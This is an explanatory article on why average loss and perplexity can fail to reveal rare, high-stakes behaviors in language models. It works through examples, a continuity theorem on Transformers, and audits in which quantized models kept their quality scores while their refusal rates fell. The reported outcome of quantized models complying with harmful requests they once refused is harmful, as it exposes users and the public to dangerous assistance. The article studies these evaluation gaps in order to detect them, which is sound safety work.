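# Average-loss objectives and the neglect of rare but high-stakes model behaviors

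## How an average loss weighs a rare behavior

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a vast body of existing text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, a formula scores the prediction, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to improve the average score. Developers use the same kind of average later when they compress a model, train a smaller copy of it or choose between two versions. But some of the behavior that people most want from a chatbot takes up very little text. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent can depend on one word, as can an admission of ignorance. The concern is that the average score could stay good even if the model lost such behaviors.

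### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, put a probability of 0.9 on "Paris". The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of 0.9, about 0.1. With a probability of 0.01 the loss would be 4.6. (The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, define this per-token loss as

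ℓₜ = −log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where q is the model's distribution over next tokens and xₜ the token that actually came. The cross-entropy loss L is the mean of ℓₜ over all the tokens in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of L. Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 6.43 corresponds to a loss of about 1.86 nats, which is what a model would score if it spread its probability evenly over 6.43 candidates at every position.

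KL divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all tokens y

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Researchers use it to compare two models' predictions at the same position in a text, such as those of an original model and its compressed version. If the text follows distribution p in some context and the model predicts q, the expected loss there equals the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q). The entropy is unpredictability that no model can remove, and KL(p‖q) is the model's own error.

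Now sort the tokens by the kind of context they stand in: recipes, Python code, requests for help with a weapon. If kind k holds a share wₖ of all tokens, and the model's mean loss on those tokens is Lₖ, then

L = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ

The weights are shares of text and nothing else. Anyone who cares about consequences would write a different sum. Let fₖ be the share of prompts that belong to kind k, rₖ the rate at which the model handles them badly, and cₖ the cost of one bad answer. The expected harm per prompt is

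H = Σₖ fₖ rₖ cₖ

A kind of prompt with a tiny share can still dominate H, because its cost may be enormous. L contains no term for cost.

### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 should be refused, that answers are 300 tokens long, and that the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies. The tokens that decide these refusals are then one in 300,000. If a change to the model lowers the probability of the refusing token from 0.99 to 0.01, the loss at that token rises by about 4.6 nats. Averaged over 300,000 tokens, this adds about 0.000015 nats to the loss and raises a perplexity of 6.43 to about 6.4301, even though the model now refuses 1 in 100 such requests instead of 99. An improvement of 0.00002 nats on ordinary tokens would be enough to give the damaged model the lower average loss.

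The loss changes at only one token because developers score the model on a reference text, so the model already has the reference's first token as input when it predicts the second. After "Sorry", the rest of an apology is easy to predict, even for a model that would almost never begin its own answer with that word. An averaged KL divergence has the same weakness. The divergence between the old and new predictions at the deciding token is about 4.5 nats (counting every token except the refusing one as a single alternative), but averaging divides it by the same 300,000.

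Expected harm, H, behaves quite differently from average loss. Suppose the model gives a bad answer to 5% of ordinary prompts, each causing 1 unit of harm, and that complying with a dangerous request causes 1,000 units. These harm values are invented, but the general result does not depend much on them. The change raises H from about 0.06 to about 1.04, roughly a factor of seventeen.

Whether a model refuses a prompt is a matter of probability, though people tend to think of a model as either willing or unwilling. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) examined real conversation logs from 15 chatbots and found many near-identical prompts, some of them exact duplicates, that the same model refused in one session and answered in another. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a fall in the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.01 translates fairly directly into what users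 experience.

One in 1,000 is a round number, and chat logs constrain it only loosely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using a release that excludes toxic prompts. Beam refused 2.3% of the prompts, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Because some of those refusals were surely needless and the toxic prompts were excluded, these rates don't show what share of all prompts models should refuse. Toxicity rates tend to be higher. In *WildChat* (2024), 10.46% of user turns were flagged by at least one of two automatic classifiers, and *ShareChat* (2025) puts the share of toxic conversations between roughly 3% on Perplexity and 13% on Grok. But these counts include insults and obscenity, most of which don't call for refusal.

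The most serious messages are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. So one in 1,000 looks too low for refusals of every kind and too high for some of the cases that matter most. The conclusion holds at both rates, since the perplexity in the example would reach 6.433 with 3% of prompts and 6.43001 with 0.01%.

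Refusals are also short. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets and found a mean length of 377 characters, or perhaps 90 tokens. If one prompt in 1,000 calls for a refusal and other answers average 300 tokens, refusals make up only about 0.03% of the answer tokens.

The example concerns a rare context. It does not concern an unlikely token, and the two are easy to confuse. Written out in full, the expected loss has two weights in it:

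L = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) ln q(y|x)

The outer sum runs over contexts x and the inner one over next tokens y. A dangerous request is a rare context, so p(x) is small, but within it the refusing token had a probability of 0.99. An honesty caveat may well have a large p(x) and a small p(y|x), because factual questions are common but "I'm not sure" is an unlikely way to begin answering most of them. A method that trims unlikely tokens could therefore remove the caveat and keep the refusal, while a method that puts less effort into rare prompts could remove the refusal and keep the caveat.

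### Why a small weight is not enough

Given enough capacity and data, the model with the lowest average loss also matches the data in rare contexts. In each context the model's own error is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, and the loss adds these errors with positive weights, so the sum is lowest only when every error is zero. A weight of one in 300,000 affects how much an error in that context raises the average, but not which model minimizes it. The small weight therefore does not show that training on an average makes a model bad at refusing. However, if the reference answers comply with dangerous requests, the model with the lowest loss will comply too.

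The logarithm also lets a small number of very bad predictions move the mean a good deal. Accuracy counts every error equally, however confident, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual next token nears zero. At a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats. Guo and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and compared a teacher model with a student that had learned only from the teacher's five most likely tokens at each position. The student's median loss was lower than the teacher's (0.525 against 0.609), so it did better on the typical token. But its mean loss was higher (1.708 against 1.442) because of a tail of tokens that it predicted badly.

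Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, saw a similar pattern in larger models. Across about 10 million tokens of test text, losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The lost refusal in the example produces a loss of 6.6 bits, which is within that range. It goes unnoticed because so many ordinary hard-to-guess tokens, such as names and numbers, presumably have similar losses.

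A small weight in the average loss doesn't by itself cause a model to neglect a rare behavior. Neglect also requires that the context be absent from the data, that the model run out of capacity or training steps before learning the context, or that nobody look beyond the mean.

### Absent data and scarce capacity

The simplest case is a context that never appears in the training data. It has zero weight in the average loss, so a model can minimize that loss whatever it does there. Among the refusals that von Recum and colleagues gathered from public training sets, none concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. They searched by similarity to refusals they had already found, so they may have missed some, and the leading companies keep their own training sets private. Still, a developer who relied on those public sets would have to hope that refusals about shoplifting and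 forged documents carry over to nerve agents. They may, but the average loss on that data can't show whether they do.

A model that is short of capacity can fail to learn facts even when its training data contains them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on ordinary web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then tested the model's recall by having it complete sentences about these people. Recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to rise steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

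Their explanation treats the model as a knapsack of limited size. To minimize total loss, each unit of capacity should go where it lowers the loss most. Storing an isolated fact about one person lowers the loss only on the few sentences about that person, whereas learning general patterns of web text lowers it all the time. Below some threshold, the model does best by storing almost none of the biographies. The threshold falls as models grow, following a power law, and similar jumps appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Here the average objective does cause the neglect, because a model can achieve a lower loss by ignoring the biographies.

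It is less clear that refusals suffer in this way. The 320,000 biographies share no rule from which a model could work out someone's birthday, while a single disposition to decline dangerous requests could cover thousands of prompts using little capacity. A capacity shortage would therefore probably affect obscure knowledge more than refusals, at least in large models. This is only a plausibility argument, however, and Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold for a task with a simple rule, computing the slope of a line through two points.

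### Too few training steps

The idea that models learn frequent things first has a history of its own. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model's abilities come in discrete pieces, which they named quanta. (Their "quantization" has nothing to do with the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits.) In the simplest version each prediction depends on one skill. Skill k matters for a fraction pₖ of predictions, and learning it lowers the loss on those from b to a. Once a model has learned the n most frequent skills, its expected loss is

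Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σ pₖ, summed over all k greater than n

This loss is also a weighted sum, and only the part due to skills the model hasn't learned can still be reduced. Any of three limits can set n, the number of skills learned. A finite network has room for only so many skills, each skill needs a minimum number of examples in the data, and learning takes time. If the number of steps needed to learn skill k is proportional to 1/pₖ, where pₖ is how often the skill comes up, then a skill that comes up a thousandth as often takes a thousand times as long to learn.

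In an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, each one rather suddenly, while the overall loss declined smoothly. Evidence for the same pattern in real language models was more tentative. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, looked at the mechanism more closely. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss. In their simplest illustration, every class of token has one parameter w of its own, whose ideal value is zero. If the class has frequency π and the step size is α, then after t steps

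w(t) = (1 − απ)ᵗ w(0)

With a step size of 1, the error on a class that makes up a tenth of the data halves in about seven steps. For a class that makes up one in 300,000 examples, halving the error takes about 208,000 steps. A larger step size doesn't solve this, because it makes training unstable on the frequent classes.

Most language models, however, are trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the frequency largely cancels out in the illustration. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with each method and sorted the tokens into ten groups by frequency. Adam made progress on all ten groups, while plain gradient descent, run on random batches as is usual, made little or no progress on the rare ones.

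This result does not settle anything about refusals, for two reasons. First, the token to predict in the experiment is itself rare, whatever its context, whereas a refusal begins with a common word in an uncommon situation. The parameters that produce the refusal probably serve many other purposes too, in which case Adam's rescaling would follow the frequent uses rather than the rare one. Second, rare words together make up most of a text, so slow learning on them shows in the average loss. Kunstner and colleagues contrast this with a two-class problem split 99 to 1, where failure on the small class may have little effect on the average. Dangerous requests look much more like that small class.

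Later work has mostly complicated the rule that models learn more frequent skills first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time inversely proportional to frequency is expected only under plain gradient descent. It offers a "Domino" model as an alternative, without claiming that it fully describes how loss scales. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews other accounts that give more importance to prerequisites, in which a model learns the component tasks before the composite one.

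*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) confirms that sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, has an advantage when word frequencies resemble those of natural language, but finds that the advantage reverses when frequencies fall off more steeply. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Adam can leave large gaps between how well a model learns common and rare classes, and a newer optimizer, Muon, evens these out. How much a shortage of training steps impairs the learning of a rare behavior therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the average loss.

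### Objective and metric

The remaining cause, that nobody looks beyond the mean, differs from the others because it involves no failure of learning. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) observe in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity is both a loss to minimize and a measure of how good the finished model is. "Averaging neglects rare behaviors" can therefore mean either that minimizing an average causes a model to lose the behavior or never acquire it, or that the behavior disappears for any reason and the average does not reflect the change.

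The two claims need different evidence. Testing the first requires changing the objective, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the behavior survives. Kunstner and colleagues did something close to this when they gave rare classes more weight and found that plain gradient descent improved. Training on the group of examples the model handles worst is a more drastic version of the same idea. The second claim can be tested on a single finished model by measuring its refusal rate separately and comparing it with its perplexity. A low perplexity alongside a collapsed refusal rate proves that perplexity did not reflect the loss of refusals, but it doesn't show what caused that loss.

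An average loss can hide improvements as well as failures. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the training loss by groups of similar examples, in both arithmetic and English text, and finds abrupt improvements in particular groups that the overall curve smooths out. The mean can also rise sharply when only a few answers have become worse. Guo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 120 made-up facts for 12 passes through the data. Between the fifth and twelfth passes, its mean loss on test questions rose by 60%, but its error rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%, because a few answers had become much less probable while the rest were fine. Veličković and colleagues prove that one wrong token in a long text can have almost no effect on the average loss.

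The practical remedy is to test rare cases separately. Suicidal users' conversations with ChatGPT are too scarce for OpenAI to judge how the model handles them from ordinary traffic alone, so the company also runs a separate evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult ones. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the rates do not carry over to everyday use. If they did, a 14-point improvement on 0.05% of messages would raise the average over all messages by 0.007 points.

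## A proof that low perplexity can hide a wrong answer

Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem that covers a broad class of language models. Roughly, if a model can copy one very long sequence correctly and confidently, there must be another sequence that it copies wrongly with an average loss almost as low.

### The theorem

The model receives a string of 0s and 1s, then a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly. Copying suits a proof because the right answer is unambiguous.

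The model must be a decoder-only Transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots, in which each prediction depends only on the tokens so far. It must also be "compact", meaning that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text grows. Most position schemes in common use meet this condition. The proof also assumes greedy decoding (the model always outputs its most probable token) and a tiny positive minimum for every probability, so that no single loss is infinite. Finally, it assumes that the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string α, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.

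The proof relies mostly on an earlier result by Pasten, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), who proved in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that compact decoder-only Transformers are continuous in the following sense. For every tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on prompt length.

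Changing one token in a long enough prompt hardly affects a Transformer's prediction. This is because a Transformer combines information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average. When all the inputs to attention are bounded, no token's weight can exceed a fixed multiple of another's, so each token's share of the average shrinks as the prompt grows.

Now take the first N bits of α, with N larger than 1/δ, and flip one of them to get a new string β. The model's predictions for β stay within ε of its predictions for α. Because it was confident about α, its most probable bit is the same at every step, so when it should copy β it outputs α, which is wrong in one place. Let M be the largest loss that the floor allows. The average loss on β, also called its log-perplexity, is then at most

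−ln(1 − γ − ε) + M/N

Longer strings permit a smaller ε and shrink M/N, so the bound approaches −ln(1 − γ). For a model that puts 0.99 on each bit, that is about 0.01 nats. The log-perplexity tends to zero only if the model is completely certain (γ = 0). The function that computes a language model's probabilities never yields exactly 1, apart from rounding, so zero is an idealization, though a model can come very close to it. (Veličković and colleagues score each bit given the model's own earlier outputs. Under the usual scoring against a reference text, the token right after the flipped bit also escapes the guarantee, which adds at most another M/N.)

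Suppose a model copies 10,000 tokens and is nearly certain of every correct token except one, to which it gives a probability of 0.001. That token has a loss of 6.9 nats, which adds about 0.0007 to the average loss and raises the perplexity from 1 to about 1.0007. In a 100-token answer, the same error would add about 0.07 to the average. The chance of copying the whole text correctly depends on the sum of the losses, which averaging dilutes. If the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, that chance is e^(−NL), where N is the number of tokens and L is the average loss, or about one in 1,000 here.

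Evaluation settings can change perplexity much more than such an error does. In *Rethinking Perplexity*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen2.5-14B on segments of different lengths. Its perplexity was 10.17 with 1,024-token segments and 8.16 with 8,192-token ones. That is a difference of 0.22 nats in average loss, more than 300 times the effect of the bad token.

Averaging hides the copying error, but the cause is continuity, which holds for a compact Transformer whatever its training loss. Veličković and colleagues show that if the loss on α goes to zero as the strings get longer, so does the gradient on β, which leaves almost nothing to correct the mistake. Putting more weight on the flipped bit might push the failure out to longer strings, but no weighting could remove it from a model that stays compact and confident on α.

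### From bit strings to real prompts

To test the theory, Veličković and colleagues compared strings of zeros with strings that were all zeros except for a final 1. They trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and prompted Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed while the losses on the two kinds of string converged. Gemma's results were noisy because the model sometimes miscounted and predicted a line break or the end of its answer.

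In a test closer to ordinary use, Pasten and colleagues took 100 short Python functions, made a second version of each with a one-token syntax error, and asked models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, Gemma 3 12B in 9% and Gemma 3 4B in 7%. Phi-4, trained largely on code, never changed its answer. These models are small by current standards, and the larger Gemma was slightly more sensitive than the smaller one, so the rates probably don't carry over to leading models.

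The theorem guarantees that a bad β exists near α, but not that anyone will ever type it. It also gives no value of δ for any real model, so "long enough" could mean a thousand tokens or a billion. Continuity guarantees nothing for a short request for help with a weapon, because the dangerous words make up much of the prompt. A better analogy would be one dangerous sentence inside a very long harmless document, though its position would still matter. Pasten and colleagues found that changes near the end of a prompt had the most effect and early changes almost none.

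The continuity result's assumptions exclude position encodings that grow without bound and attention that developers rescale with the logarithm of the text's length. They also exclude models that write out reasoning whose length grows with the input. What compact Transformers can do with such reasoning is an open theoretical question.

Random sampling also weakens the conclusion. If the model assigns probability 0.9999 to each correct bit, it will get at least one bit wrong in about 63% of 10,000-bit copies, so it can't reliably copy even α. The argument for greedy decoding applies to sampling only while the expected number of wrong bits, Nγ, is well below one and the continuity error summed over the string is also small.

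### Choosing between models by perplexity

Veličković and colleagues also argue that perplexity can favor the wrong model when there is just one token to predict and nothing to dilute. They consider a yes-or-no task and a model that is right with frequency a and always puts probability 1 − γ on the answer it prefers. Its log-perplexity is

L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

The table applies this formula to three invented models. The last column gives the share of answers each model would get right if it sampled them from its probabilities.

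| Model | Accuracy | Confidence (1 − γ) | Log-perplexity | Right answers when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 68% |
| Confident | 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 | 84% |

The moderate model has the lowest perplexity of the three, although it is the least accurate. The confident model would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match that perplexity, because the logarithm penalizes each confident mistake heavily. Whether the moderate model is a bad choice depends on how people use it. Under sampling, it gives more right answers than the hesitant model, so perplexity ranks those two correctly. But perplexity ranks the confident model last, even though that model gives the most right answers under sampling and also beats the moderate model under greedy decoding.

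It is harder to establish how often this happens in practice. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Transformers notoriously struggle to generalize parity to longer strings, so this is close to a worst case. Still, it suggests being most wary of perplexity where the test data differ from the training data, as unusual and dangerous requests may well do.

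### When a few tokens dominate the mean

In the theorem, the mean loss barely changes when the model makes an error. Guo and colleagues had the opposite problem, because a few badly predicted tokens raised the mean loss even while typical predictions improved.

The experiment with 120 made-up facts used Qwen2.5-1.5B and put each fact into 30 question-and-answer phrasings, 20 for training and 10 for testing. After the fourth of the 12 passes through the data, mean loss began to rise, eventually by 60%, while recall barely fell. The worst losses came mostly from fill-in-the-blank phrasings such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the model predicted a question mark instead of "Skyhold". It answered the same questions correctly in other forms, so it had not forgotten the facts.

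Across the 12 passes, the median loss tracked the error rate much better than the mean did (correlations of 0.84 and 0.27). But the mean was more useful for deciding when to stop, because it was lowest on the pass with the best recall. The median kept shrinking towards zero and was lowest on the twelfth pass. The mean moved in the right direction but overstated the size of the change.

Their experiment on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predictions. Besides the student limited to the teacher's five most likely tokens, they trained students with a limit K of 15 or 40 and one with no limit. All had the same size and design as the teacher. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 200 story continuations from each model from 1 to 5.

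| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, K = 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, K = 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, K = 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student with the worst mean loss got the best rating. Its lead over the student that learned from all tokens is statistically clear, but its lead over the teacher is within the margin of error. Across 15 checkpoints of the teacher and its students, mean loss correlated with the rating at only −0.22, compared with −0.94 for median loss. Both correlations were about −0.98 across 18 checkpoints of ordinarily trained models that differed only in size, learning rate or length of training. So mean loss predicts the rating well as long as the models' loss distributions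 have similar shapes, but truncating the teacher's predictions changes that shape.

The set-up probably made the K = 5 student look better than it was. Every model wrote its stories by sampling from its 40 most probable tokens, so the student's failure to learn unlikely tokens did little harm to its stories. On the validation text, the student's loss exceeded 10 nats on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher. Those tokens contribute at least 0.29 nats to the student's mean loss of 1.708, but a judge reading short children's stories would hardly notice their absence. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean, and they keep the mean for cases where rare tokens matter.

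### Badly predicted tokens and high-stakes tokens

Neither statistic identifies the tokens on which a refusal depends. A token is in the tail of the loss distribution because the model gave it a low probability, regardless of what happens if the model gets it wrong. A character's name in a story may have a loss of 8 nats and not matter, while the first token of a refusal has a loss of only 0.01 nats if the model still refuses 99% of the time.

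A refusal can stay out of the high-loss tail even after the model has lost it. If its probability falls to 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats, which is below the 95th percentile for the TinyStories teacher (5.57), so it would not rank among the worst 5% of that teacher's tokens. A half-lost refusal is even harder to spot. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats, close to the teacher's median, although the model now complies with half of the dangerous requests.

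Using the median loss does not solve this either. The median stays the same however large the losses above it grow, so a model could give every refusal in the data a near-zero probability and keep the same median. The mean would rise at least a little, so replacing it with the median discards what little signal there was about rare, high-stakes behavior.

### Choosing which tokens count

Another approach is to decide in advance which tokens matter and average only over those. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for long documents in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that lower perplexity consistently accompanies better task performance on short texts, but that the link is much weaker when a model has to use information from far back in a long text. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026)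 likewise reports that neither pretraining loss nor long-context training loss correlates well with long-context ability.

Fang and colleagues began with a test in which the model reads many lines, each assigning a number to a label, and then reports the number for one label. Most of the reply repeats the question. Perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the reply had almost no relation to accuracy.

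Ordinary text doesn't come with its answers marked, so they used a capable model as an evaluator to find the equivalent tokens. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the most recent part (4,096 tokens in the main experiments). A token is a key token if it passes both of these tests:

ln p(token | all text) − ln p(token | recent text) > 2

ln p(token | all text) > −2

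A token counts as key if the distant text makes it more than 7.4 times as likely and the evaluator, given the full text, assigns it a probability above 0.135. LongPPL is the perplexity over key tokens alone. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

Across nine models, LongPPL had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with scores on three long-context benchmarks. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33, the last two with the wrong sign. Nine models is a small sample, but LongPPL has since proved useful elsewhere. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, fitted a formula to the LongPPL of 100 training runs and used it to predict results for a model more than three times larger than any in the fit, with an average error below 2% on a logarithmic scale.

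Fang and colleagues also gave such tokens more weight in training, which tests whether the plain average had limited the model's performance. In the most favorable setting, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the number-retrieval test after 200 steps was 46%, compared with 24% under the ordinary loss. With different training text, the added weight raised accuracy only from 14% to 16%.

LongPPL can do badly outside the purpose it was built for. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied it to short chains of reasoning, where it tracked results less well than ordinary perplexity (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82). LongPPL also needs enough key tokens to average over. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that texts with fewer than 10 key tokens often gave unstable values, some of them extremely large.

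LongPPL would not work for refusals or honesty caveats as it stands. Its second test excludes tokens to which the evaluator assigns low probability even with the full text, and this would remove many honesty caveats. A version for refusals could compare the evaluator's predictions with and without the dangerous part of a request. The evaluator would have to be a model that refuses reliably. Fang and colleagues found that when a model selected its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguished good long-context models from bad ones. A model that had stopped refusing would presumably be just as bad at identifying where refusals belong.

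## Quantized models that kept their quality scores and lost refusals

People who run open models on their own hardware commonly quantize them first, storing the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They then check that quality hasn't suffered, and may take a good result as a sign that safety hasn't either. That assumption is convenient to test because the quantized model can be compared with the original.

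### How quantization works

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 values. A 4-bit number can take only 16. Post-training quantization (PTQ) replaces each weight of a finished model with the nearest value available. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounded version of a number x as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

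where s is the spacing between neighboring values and z is an offset. A group of weights shares one spacing, which depends on the group's range. With b bits, s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1). If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.7, 4 bits give steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. A single outlier of 5.2 would stretch the steps to 0.4, and every weight between −0.2 and 0.2 would become zero.

Plain rounding ignores what a layer does with its weights. GPTQ, a widely used method, tries to keep each layer's output the same. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W, so GPTQ runs a small calibration text through the model and looks for rounded weights with a low reconstruction error:

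E = ‖WX − Q(W)X‖²

The quantization method rounds some weights, adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far, and repeats. Wee and colleagues calibrate on 128 samples of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

X has one column per token, so E adds up squared errors over tokens, like any average-loss objective. Take one row of W and let d be its rounding error. With N calibration tokens, that row contributes

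N · dᵀCd, where C = XXᵀ / N

to E. The matrix C is an average over the calibration tokens, and the error depends on the text only through it. Suppose a direction v in the layer's inputs becomes active only when a user asks for something dangerous. If the calibration text contains no such request, vᵀCv is zero, and a rounding error along v costs nothing. If one token in 300,000 activates v, the error costs almost nothing. GPTQ's adjustments could even push error into such directions, since it is cheapest there.

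Averaging could therefore cause quantized models to lose refusals, as well as hide the loss. But this argument shows only that the objective permits the loss. With no rounding error, the model would refuse exactly as before, and the inputs that lead to a refusal probably overlap a good deal with those of ordinary text. E also doesn't measure next-token probabilities, so the refusing token could be as likely as before or become improbable at the same value of E.

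### Answers that change while the average holds

Researchers knew before the recent safety studies that compressed models' behavior could differ from the originals' more than their scores did. For the 2024 paper *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to five Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights, kept flips to about 1% or less.

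Adding a little random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B had the same effect. Accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems went from 49.4% to 49.0%, but 8.2% of answers flipped.

Quantization turns about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. This is surprising because, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the model's two most probable options. Quantization disturbs most questions by a similar amount, so an answer changes mainly where the margin is narrow. Wrong answers tend to have narrower margins, so they change more often, which roughly offsets their lower chance of becoming right when they change.

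Perplexity has the same problem, because increases in some tokens' probabilities can cancel decreases in others. Dutta and colleagues recommend also reporting the KL divergence from the original model, which can't cancel this way because it is never negative at any position. KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, averaging it still dilutes the effect of a changed refusal.

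Refusals also differ from exam answers because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has almost none left to gain, so random changes can lower the total but hardly raise it.

### An audit of 51 combinations

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether good quality scores could justify skipping safety tests. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, including six baselines. The six models come from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and have 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most combinations use GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, at several levels of compression. The other 11 are 4-bit versions, six made with GPTQ and five with AWQ, which accounts for the size of a layer's inputs when rounding the weights.

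Kadadekar tested the quality of each combination on 735 prompts, scoring the answers with BERTScore (similarity in meaning to a reference text), ROUGE-L (overlap in wording) and a measure of coherence. Another 468 prompts tested safety, including refusals of harmful requests. A combination is a "hidden danger" if quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or rises, while refusals fall by at least 10 points. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, narrowly missed the quality threshold.

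| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
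| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | GGUF Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per combination. A fall of 12.27 points would then be 27 prompts.

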